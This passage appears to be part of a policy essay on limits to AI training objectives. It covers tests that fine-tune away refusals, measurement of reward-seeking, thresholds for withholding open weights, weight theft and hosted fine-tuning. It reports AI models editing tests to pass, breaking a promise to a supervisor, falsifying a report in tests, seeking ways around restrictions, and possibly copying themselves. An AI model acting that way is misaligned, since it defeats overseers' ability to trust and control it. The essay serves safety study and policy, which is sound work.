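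They compared the result with o3, a closed model. In biology, they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their findings with figures from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 | Below the expert consensus (80%) |
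| Long answers on biological threats | Below o3, level with the open models | Above the approximate baseline (20%) |
| Errors in published protocols | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the baseline (54%) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3, clearly above the open models | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Three points below o3 | No baseline |
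| Cyber ranges without hints | 0%, the same as o3 | No baseline |

The model card, which covers the final release and not the near-final version in the study, puts o3 first on laboratory know-how as well.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. The released model scored zero on the threat questions because it declined to answer them. In cybersecurity, the model had never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. It didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Its gain on the professional challenges was within the margin of error. The researchers also had the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts and tried a procedure that picks the best of several possible next actions. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

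Wallace and colleagues concluded that even the fine-tuned model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below "High" in both domains. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a capability rated High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In the original abstract, they wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version published at a 2026 conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

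The researchers list many of the study's weaknesses. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The more important finding for training limits is that most failures in the cyber tests came from poor general agency rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Weak planning held the score down, and training on 264 puzzles did little to improve it. Training the model to be a better agent first might have produced a different result.

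### The category OpenAI left out

The Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in this category if having it is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI tested gpt-oss as released and with refusals removed, but did not train it to do better in this category.

Wallace and colleagues give two reasons: the model was not close to High, and incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise "these agentic capabilities" substantially. They explain the second reason in an appendix. The main reinforcement learning run had already included many software and research tasks, so they expected little hidden ability to remain.

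The first reason was sound for this model, because o3 and o4-mini scored highest on every self-improvement benchmark in the model card, and OpenAI did not consider them close to High either. The second reason was a prediction that no experiment tested.

A model that has already been through extensive reinforcement learning can still improve substantially with more training. GLM-5.3's predecessor was such a model, and more post-training on the same base raised the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 46.2 to 66.9, according to *GLM-5.3*. On AutomationBench, another test of agents, the score rose from 26.2 to 48.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai applied its existing training recipe to a larger and more varied set of practice environments.

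The two cases differ in ways that favour OpenAI's judgement. GLM-5.3 is about six times the size of gpt-oss-120b, and Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker in the study could. Still, a developer should measure how much further training could improve a model rather than assume the gain would be small.

OpenAI's researchers expected little gain from further training because gpt-oss had already had so much of it. A model trained under a limit has had little or no outcome-based training over long horizons, so the same reasoning implies a large gain. A developer that adopts a training limit should therefore test agency first.

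### Training away refusals

A year later, Thinking Machines, which runs the Tinker training service, ran a narrower test on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes fine-tuning variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

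This corresponds to the first stage of the gpt-oss study. The company's account mentions no further training to build skill in either domain. Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, which may be most of what matters when the concern is its knowledge.

Testing a variant that never refuses shows much less about agency. Models don't normally refuse to work on a long software project, so the variant should score about the same on one as the original model. The test could show that a capable agent would carry out an attack if asked, but not how much better it would plan after someone had rewarded it for finishing week-long tasks.

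Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also examined Inkling before release for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Thinking Machines lists that work separately from the fine-tuning study. Apollo assessed the dispositions of the model as released, and the rewards used by whoever trains it next could change them.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A test for training limits must measure a model's disposition as well as its skill. Disposition is hard to measure because a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what the model believes about the grader.

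They generate thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, and fine-tune two copies of a model on them. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then write code. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader for, leadership against) − logit R(grader against, leadership for),

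where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure useful when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%. The documents have to set two parties against each other because, in early trials that described only one party's taste, models inferred that other parties shared it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please the user appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

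The o3 result comes from four checkpoints (saved versions) of a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The shift towards the grader appears in the average over 14 coding tests, while the models' choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, Δ rose from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. A separate test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

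The result most relevant to released weights comes from two open-weight models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation that did not develop them, had trained with outcome-based reward. The models were rewarded for passing coding tests, with no supervision of the steps, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding-style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Similar training can affect two models very differently, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another.

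The tasks in these experiments were mostly short, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. The researchers also needed many attempts to get the documents right, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean the test was poorly set up. This caveat also applies to the negative finding on Olmo 3. A low Δ therefore cannot rule out reward-seeking. Changes in Δ between versions of the same model are more reliable, because any bias in the documents affects every version.

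### A test for training limits

A developer can combine these pieces into a test suited to a limit on reward type and horizon. It runs the test on every set of weights it intends to publish, including any base model. If outsiders could obtain recordings of agents' work, the developer first trains the model to imitate some of them. It then applies reinforcement learning, with reward only for the final result, a discount factor of 1, and tasks long enough for early choices to affect the outcome.

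The developer repeats the test at several budgets, each ten times the previous one. Each budget needs its own run and settings, because the early part of an expensive run poorly represents how someone with little money would train the model.

After each run, the developer takes two measurements on tasks that the training did not include. The first is task length, H, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The second is Δ, with the grader set against the developer. Covering three coding styles and one honesty test, each in both directions, would take eight fine-tuned copies per budget. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies for each o3 checkpoint on coding style alone, because they compared four parties.

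The following numbers are invented.

| Spent on further training | Task length H | Reward-seeking Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 minutes | 0.2 |
| $10,000 | 1 hour | 0.5 |
| $100,000 | 2 hours | 1.2 |
| $1 million | 4 hours | 1.9 |
| $10 million (extrapolated) | 8 hours | 2.6 |

In this example, task length doubles with each tenfold increase in spending, so for a budget B of at least $10,000

H(B) = 4 hours × 2^x, where x = log₁₀(B / $1 million).

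Suppose the most capable plausible outsider could spend $10 million, and a rule requires the developer to withhold any model that could reach ten hours. The forecast of eight hours is below that limit, but three trained models give only a rough estimate of the slope. If the true growth per tenfold increase lies anywhere between 1.6 and 2.6 times, the forecast runs from 6.4 to 10.4 hours. Since nobody can take back published weights, the developer should use the upper figure and withhold this model.

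The extrapolated Δ of 2.6 would correspond to a model that uses a style 79% of the time when the grader favors it and 21% when the grader doesn't. This forecast is less reliable than the one for task length, because nobody has measured how reward-seeking changes with an outsider's budget. A steep rise is better treated as a warning than as a number to compare with a threshold.

Extrapolation can fail in two ways. A curve may flatten because the training method has broken down, as GRPO did in the experiments by Hou and colleagues, in which case a better method would raise it again. A skill may also develop sooner than the extrapolation predicts. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. Extrapolating one tenfold step beyond the last measurement is reasonable, but extrapolating three steps would be little better than guessing.

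### When to test again

What further training can produce depends on methods, tools and prices, so a test result goes out of date even though the weights stay the same. A developer should test again after any of four kinds of change.

A developer that had tested with GRPO would have recorded a ceiling that no longer applied after Hou and colleagues published SAO, a more stable training method.

Browsing produced a good part of the gain in the biology half of the gpt-oss study. New tools or training material could have a similar effect on planning, such as better software for running agents, a large public set of practice tasks, or records of a stronger model's work.

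Prompt-based tests may be enough if customers can only query the model. The provider needs to run the full test before it opens reinforcement fine-tuning or publishes the weights.

In the invented example, the central forecast reaches ten hours once the cost of training falls by slightly more than half. The developer can calculate the price at which this happens during the first test and commit to repeating the test when the market price falls to that level.

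If a new test gives a bad result, a provider of hosted fine-tuning can tighten the service. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found problems, but it cannot withdraw the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. For open weights, a test after release can only warn people who need to prepare and inform the decision about the next model.

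The first test of an open-weight model therefore has to allow for better methods and lower prices in future. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, similarly recommends more conservative triggers in capability tests before an open release, because the developer loses most of its controls afterwards.

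### Who should run it

The developer has the computing power, the training software and the people who know the model best. It also has a reason to want the test to find little capability, and it can easily get that result without falsifying anything, by stopping training early, choosing unsuitable tasks or not using its best method.

OpenAI had its work reviewed by METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI models, and by the outside researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers read a draft, received unpublished details of the data and methods, and questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they called urgent. It rejected a recommendation to let the model choose the best of several attempts throughout the tests. OpenAI expected this to make little difference and may have been right, but it was deciding how thoroughly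 to test a model it wanted to release. SecureBio also tested a fine-tuned version itself, though only in biology.

The case is stronger for giving outsiders the weights than for giving them a draft. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks audits with full access to the model as one of the two most important techniques for open releases. It calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step".

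It would make sense for the developer to do the training, since few others could do it as well. An independent evaluator would set the budgets, keep the test tasks secret, read the training logs and repeat at least one of the cheaper runs with its own methods. If the evaluator's $100,000 run beat the developer's run at the same budget, the developer's other results would be suspect too.

The evaluator's instructions would also have to cover the model's disposition explicitly. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their framework's list of open-weight risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if evidence appears. A developer could follow the list without ever measuring reward-seeking, and the evidence would then be slow to appear.

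### The cost, and the danger of building the model

The three training runs in the example cost a total of $1.11 million, nine-tenths of it for the largest. Failed runs, practice tasks, graders and staff would add to that, as would measuring how long each task takes a skilled person. A frontier company can afford this, but a university group that publishes small models cannot, and it would make little sense to ask the group to pay for such tests unless its models come near the limit.

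The danger is harder to weigh, because the test produces the agent that the limit was meant to prevent. Someone could steal the agent, or the company could be tempted to use it. It could also cause harm during training, when it is already running commands, whereas a biology model that answers dangerous questions does no harm until somebody asks one. OpenAI's long-horizon model looked for ways around its restrictions during internal use.

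A strict limit on training objectives would also forbid the test, so the rule needs an exception for it. The exception should require the developer to run the test on isolated computers and bar it from using the resulting model for any other work. Once an evaluator has checked the results, the developer should also have to delete the weights and any recorded attempts that another model could imitate. Wallace and colleagues took some similar precautions. They did not release their fine-tuned weights and published only a general description of the method.

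Starting with the smallest budget reduces the danger. If a $10,000 run already reaches the line, the developer can stop. If it doesn't, the developer can extrapolate from cheaper runs instead of building the strongest version. In the example, the developer learned enough to withhold a model that might reach ten hours, without training any version beyond four hours.

Whether the remaining danger is acceptable depends on the developer's plans. A company that intends to keep its weights private and offer no fine-tuning has little reason to build such an agent for this test. If it intends to publish the weights, outsiders are likely to attempt the same training anyway, without isolated computers or any duty to delete the result. It is safer for the developer to do the training first, with those safeguards, while it can still decide not to publish.

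## At what capability level should weights be withheld?

A developer that has estimated how capable outsiders could make its model also needs a threshold above which it keeps the weights private. The choice of what to measure matters most for models trained under a limit, because their test scores understate how capable they could become with further training.

### What the threshold could measure

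Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is the easiest to measure. For pretraining, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer knows this figure before training begins, and stopping post-training early hardly changes it.

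Training compute tracks capability only loosely. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, and therefore its pretraining compute, yet GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. Model size is no better a guide, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls it an imperfect proxy for capability and risk. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters to GLM-5.3's 753 billion, but *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks it below GLM-5.3 and above GLM-5.2. A compute threshold is most useful for deciding which models need expensive tests.

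Capability as released, S(W), describes what a model can do for people who never retrain it, probably most of its users, but not for those who do. Tse and colleagues try to correct for this by setting a lower threshold for open weights. They argue that open weights become dangerous at a lower released capability than closed models do, because the weights reach more kinds of people and run in places nobody oversees. They also recommend judging open weights by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning, which is reachable capability, R(W, B). A lower threshold on released capability gives the same answer as a threshold on reachable capability only if further training adds about the same amount to every model.

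### How the answer depends on the budget

The rule would be to release the weights only if R(W, B) is below T. Here T is the threshold, not a training procedure as before, and B is the budget of the most capable outsider the rule takes into account.

This example reuses the invented model from the discussion of testing. After $1 million of further training, it could manage four-hour tasks, and that length doubles with each tenfold increase in spending. T is again ten hours. The first four budgets below are the upper limits of budget tiers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. The top tier starts at $10 million and has no upper limit, so the last row uses $100 million.

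| Outsider's budget | Task length, central forecast | Task length, cautious forecast | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Under 1 hour | Under 1 hour | Yes |
| $50,000 | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours | Yes |
| $1 million | 4 hours | 4 hours | Yes |
| $10 million | 8 hours | 10.4 hours | No |
| $100 million | 16 hours | 27 hours | No |

The decision on whether to release the weights changes at a budget of about $21 million on the central forecast and $9 million on the cautious one. Two people who agree about the model and the threshold could still disagree about releasing it because one is thinking of a criminal gang and the other of a large company. Zhang makes a similar complaint about current misuse tests, in which two laboratories may seem to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

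Along with a budget, the rule should state how long the threshold has to hold, because published weights stay available while training gets cheaper. If the price of a given result halved every year, an outsider with $1 million could afford today's $21 million run in about four and a half years. A short period makes sense only if defences will have improved by the end of it.

Nobody can prove that R is below T, since every test gives only a lower bound on R. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The rule has to specify how a developer arrives at its cautious forecast, because otherwise "below T" would mean only that no test had yet measured R above T.

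### Should a limited model face a higher threshold?

T should not be raised for a developer that accepts a training-objective limit, even though the developer gives up some capability, because R already includes whatever the limit achieves. If limited weights cost more to turn into a capable agent, R is lower at any given budget and the model passes more easily. Raising T as well would count the same benefit twice and allow the release of weights that outsiders could train past the level considered safe for every other model.

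If the threshold applies to a model's capability at release, it needs to be lower for a model trained under a limit. In the earlier invented example, a model scored 10 under a limit and 30 after an outsider trained it further. Suppose the danger level is 25. A regulator who knows that outsiders usually add about 8 points to an ordinary model might allow the release of any model scoring below 17. The limited model would pass easily, although an outsider could train it to 30.

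The limit may still make the model safer for people who use it without modifying it, for instance if it seeks reward less. A regulator can account for this benefit with a separate requirement on the released model's disposition, without changing T.

### Whose budget should count?

Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of people who might use open weights. Ordinary users run a model with ready-made tools and published tricks for getting past refusals. Skilled developers have one machine with several processors and public fine-tuning software. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

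A budget based on what each group could do alone would be too low. According to the framework, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Likewise, one well-funded trainer who is willing to publish can supply everyone else with a model trained to plan.

Zhang describes outsiders in more detail, by technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Only people in the top two of five skill levels can alter weights directly. The time tiers run from less than a day to more than six months. Since the attributes vary independently, a small extremist group might have little money but plenty of expertise and time. A test budget could likewise include staff and weeks as well as dollars.

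The taxonomy covers people who mean to cause harm with weapons or cyberattacks. But a respectable software company, which no list of adversaries would include, may undo a training-objective limit to get a better coding agent and publish the result in good faith. So for a limit on planning, B should be the budget of the richest trainer likely to publish, whatever that trainer intends.

There is a natural ceiling on B. A company with enough money could build an equally capable model without these weights, and withholding them would then achieve little. Above that cost, the rule should stop counting. (Starting from a rival's published model may be much cheaper than starting from nothing, which is where the marginal-risk argument comes in.)

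### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues asks developers to weigh four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where the model will run, and under what oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including a misaligned model.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do without its safeguards.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

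A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threats and capability together exceed what society can absorb. In the rule, enabling capability corresponds to R, the threat source determines B, and environment and resilience determine T. T can therefore rise over time, for instance once every company that sells synthetic DNA checks its orders for dangerous sequences. It is harder to name a measure that would raise T as much for a long-term planning agent.

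The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted people or through a hosted service |
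| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess |

The condition for green is well chosen because it covers what other people might turn the model into. But the framework gives no figures for B or T, and it recommends an overall judgement instead of a test for each dimension. Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish could persuade itself that its model is green.

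Z.ai, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could be misused. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and opened a hosted service. It published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The staged release gave defenders a head start, but it could not preserve a limit on training objectives because anyone could retrain the model once the weights were public.

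Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a wider range of permanent arrangements. Most models would remain open to everyone. For a frontier model above a safety threshold but with clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download the weights, as they now do for health data from UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no arrangement is safe, the developer should not release the model. The proposal leaves it to AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as chemical weapons to set the thresholds.

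The important distinction for a training limit is between sandbox access and downloadable weights, because the provider can control what training is done only in the sandbox. An approved researcher who downloads the weights can train with any reward and any horizon, restricted only by a contract. If further training could take a model past T, the provider should keep its weights in the sandbox even when every applicant is trustworthy, because downloaded copies can leak.

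### Which harms should the threshold count?

Most published thresholds concern misuse. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

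Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. An extra 0.1% chance each year would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The author puts the increase at "somewhat more than 0.1%", but reaching 100,000 expected deaths a year would require an increase of about 0.33%, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19. The author considers the estimate very uncertain, chiefly because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

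At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much, but thinks release would probably do more good than harm. Open weights help outside researchers work on AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, which could reduce the chance of AI systems taking control from people. The author puts that chance at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Because the loss of life would be large and the benefit is uncertain, the author does not campaign for release, but thinks that people worried mainly about takeover should not campaign against it either.

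Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. A year of open release would therefore offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. If it increased the toll by the same fraction, it would add another 100,000 deaths. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so on these figures the case for release depends almost entirely on whether open weights make loss of control more or less likely.

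The author also says that open release would probably start to do more harm than good once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. These are skills of long-horizon agents, and a training-objective limit would suppress them in the released model, so a developer using these criteria would have to apply them to R.

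### Does open release make loss of control worse?

Limits on training objectives are mainly meant to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks, but the red lines they adopt from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI include it. A developer following Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a model that crossed the loss-of-control line, but would have no guidance on how much stricter that line should be for open weights.

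One argument against a rule on withholding weights is that the most capable models are closed. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail them by six months to a year. The leading companies should therefore see dangerous behaviour first and have time to warn others. If these companies keep their stronger systems under control, those systems could also help defend against weaker ones that nobody controls. Open weights also let outsiders study the problem. For example, Redwood Research used gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 in its experiments with outcome-based reward.

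People who want to include it point to who would be running the models. A frontier company has strong reasons to keep its systems under control, while somebody who downloads a model may take no precautions. In 2023, an anonymous developer instructed an early AI agent, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but a more capable agent might. Warnings also might not work, because companies might keep an incident secret and researchers disagree about what would count as serious evidence. A single developer that kept publishing weights would be enough to spread the capability, and governments would have less than a year to agree on a worldwide response.

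The lag between open and closed models gives less protection than it seems to, and it helps only if somebody uses the time. Epoch AI's estimate compares models as their developers released them, but outsiders can start closing the gap as soon as they have the weights. Z.ai made its gains with GLM-5.3 in the roughly two months between releases.

The Redwood experiments support one step of the argument for including it, because outside training made both models seek reward more. The experiments do not show that either model would escape control, and a closed developer could produce the same change in its own model.

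The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a developer cannot see what people do with published weights. Tse and colleagues list this loss of visibility first among the misuse risks. Their accident risks include fine-tuning for harmless purposes that weakens safety training, and flaws that spread from one model to the many products built on it, such as an ability to game monitoring after release. If these problems get worse in open models, loss of control presumably becomes more likely too.

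The threshold should therefore take loss of control into account. Open models' lag is a reason to expect less damage if one goes wrong, and perhaps to set T higher, but not to ignore the harm. If open models stay well below the level defenders can handle, they will pass the test and their developers will lose little.

If a model could cause several harms, a developer would publish its weights only if R is below T for each one. The budget B can differ between harms. For biological weapons, it is what a malicious group could spend, and for planning, it is what the richest likely publisher could spend, up to the cost of doing without the weights.

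The essay's point about safety research is still valid, but it is mostly an argument for giving researchers access. The essay concedes that open weights would bring much smaller benefits if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. A sandbox that allowed supervised retraining could provide much of that access for models above the threshold.

### Developers that have held weights back

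Meta is a close case. As of 12 October, the company had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder, its most capable model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta's Alexandr Wang later said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

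The explanation mixes safety with other motives, so it does not show that Meta kept the weights private because the model had crossed a danger threshold. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already written in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. He has also argued the opposite in *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe.

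Meta did publish a weaker model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the open version had extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. Lambert thinks it is probably a safety-tuned copy of Muse Spark 1.2, which was no longer Meta's newest Spark model. The weights came with software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta built the model for long-horizon work, but its announcement covers the safeguards on the model as released and does not estimate what other people's reinforcement learning could add.

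Other companies have delayed or restricted models for safety reasons. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety concerns. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, the following month. Zhang gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the public because of the model's hacking ability. This was stricter than withholding the weights alone, because Anthropic normally keeps a model's weights but sells access to the model.

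### Protection against theft

Withholding weights prevents retraining only as long as nobody steals them. If theft costs K, an outsider with a larger budget B can steal the weights and spend the rest on training, reaching R(W, B − K). In the invented example, if K is $5 million, the outsider with $10 million can still train the model to handle tasks of about six and a half hours, compared with eight if the developer had published the weights. The outsider with $1 million can't afford the theft, but if a thief posts the weights online, K falls to zero for everyone.

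The risk therefore depends on the easiest way for someone willing to publish the weights to steal them. That person may not need to break into the developer's computers. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. If 50 approved recipients each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 64%.

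Security for the weights should match the budget assumed in the release rule. A company that withholds a model because of what someone with $10 million could do with it gains little if someone could steal the weights for $100,000. Zhang based the taxonomy partly on work by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights, so a developer could use the same profile to describe who might steal the model and who might train it further.

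A developer that trains under a limit must protect the base model and any strengthened copies from its tests as well as the finished model, for as long as the threshold is meant to hold. The base model and strengthened copies may be more valuable to steal than the finished model. Tse and colleagues mention encryption schemes that would let a model run only after an authorised decryption step. These could make a stolen copy useless, but nobody has demonstrated one on a frontier model.

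The developer of a model that can copy itself has to protect the weights from the model as well as from outsiders. The model may already be working on the computers that store them.

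## Can fine-tuning be opened without handing over the choice of reward and horizon?

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Whether the developer can enforce a limit on the training objective then depends mainly on who runs the grader that computes the reward. A developer that runs the grader can read the reward rule before training starts, but if the customer runs it, the developer receives only numbers and cannot check what produced them.

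### When the provider runs the grader

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which OpenAI runs the grader. A job goes through six steps:

1. The customer uploads up to 50,000 training tasks, plus a smaller set for checking progress, and writes a grader that scores answers.
2. OpenAI screens the tasks automatically.
3. The platform has the model answer each task several times and runs the grader on every answer.
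4. The platform adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, then repeats the cycle.
5. OpenAI tests the tuned model for 13 kinds of harmful output and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail.
6. The customer uses the tuned model through OpenAI's interface.

A grader can compare an answer with a reference, use another OpenAI model to score it, or run the customer's own Python code. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, the code must finish within two minutes and has no network access. OpenAI can therefore read the reward rule for every job, and no grader can start a long project and wait for the result.

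This keeps the horizon fairly short, because an episode is a single response. The response can still be long. In OpenAI's sample log, the model produced about 3,300 reasoning tokens per attempt. The service does much less to restrict reward type. The grader receives the answer and any tool calls, but OpenAI lists no field for the reasoning behind them. Training then strengthens whatever reasoning came before a high score, which is outcome-based reward within one response. OpenAI advises customers to make tasks "guess-proof" because training would otherwise reward bad reasoning that ended in a lucky guess.

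The 13 categories cover content such as hate, self-harm instructions and illicit advice. None covers reward type or training horizon, so a customer could train a better long-term planner and pass every check.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can start jobs only until 6 January 2027. The only model it offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, was due to be shut down on 23 October 2026, so OpenAI has probably already ended this kind of training. In May 2026, Microsoft still offered it for o4-mini and, in a private preview, for GPT-5.

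### When the customer runs the training loop

Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's hosted training service, lets customers choose the reward. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that a customer's program calls over the internet to generate tokens, compute how the weights should change, apply the change and save the result. The data, rewards and training loop stay in the customer's code.

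In a typical reinforcement learning run, the customer's program gets the model's next action from Tinker and passes it to an environment, which may be on the customer's own machines. This repeats until the episode ends. The program then scores the episode however the customer likes and converts the scores into advantages. An advantage is a number attached to a token. Training makes the token more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The program then sends Tinker the tokens, their advantages, and the probabilities the model gave the tokens when it produced them.

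For four of Tinker's reinforcement learning methods, the server takes exactly those three inputs and rejects any other field, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*. These methods therefore give customers no field for declaring the reward rule.

Customers can also write their own loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works without sending the function to the server. Let L be the loss, ℓ_t the logarithm of the model's probability for token t, and θ the weights. By the chain rule,

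∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂ℓ_t) · (∂ℓ_t/∂θ), summed over the tokens.

The server first computes every ℓ_t and sends the values to the customer. The customer's machine evaluates the loss and returns the first factor, one number per token. The server computes the second factor, multiplies the two factors for each token and sums the products. The result is exact, but the method needs 50% more computation and up to three times the waiting time.

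The tokens don't have to come from the model either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 202* teaches the reinforcement learning methods using a sentence the model never generated, with an invented probability and advantage, and the server processes them normally. The example is harmless, but it shows that the server doesn't check whether the numbers come from a real attempt. A host could check this by keeping logs of what the model generated.

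Other companies offer much the same thing. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes customer-written losses through a function of the same name, and Baseten asks customers to supply advantages from their own reward model or calculation.

These services also make open weights easier to retrain. Few people own machines that can train a model the size of GLM-5.3, but Tinker's catalogue includes GLM models and goes up to a trillion parameters. The original developer cannot control how an outside host trains weights that are already public, so a rule on hosted fine-tuning would have to cover hosts as well as developers. Even then, someone with enough money could rent the hardware directly.

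### What each host can see

| | OpenAI's service | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The whole dataset, before training | Text that passes through the service, as it arrives |
| The model's attempts | All of them | Those that the model generates on the service |
| The reward rule | The grader's code or instructions | One number per token |
| The source of reference answers | Hidden | Hidden |
| How credit spreads over earlier steps | Set by OpenAI | Set by the customer and hidden |
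| The tuned model | Always | While it stays on the service |

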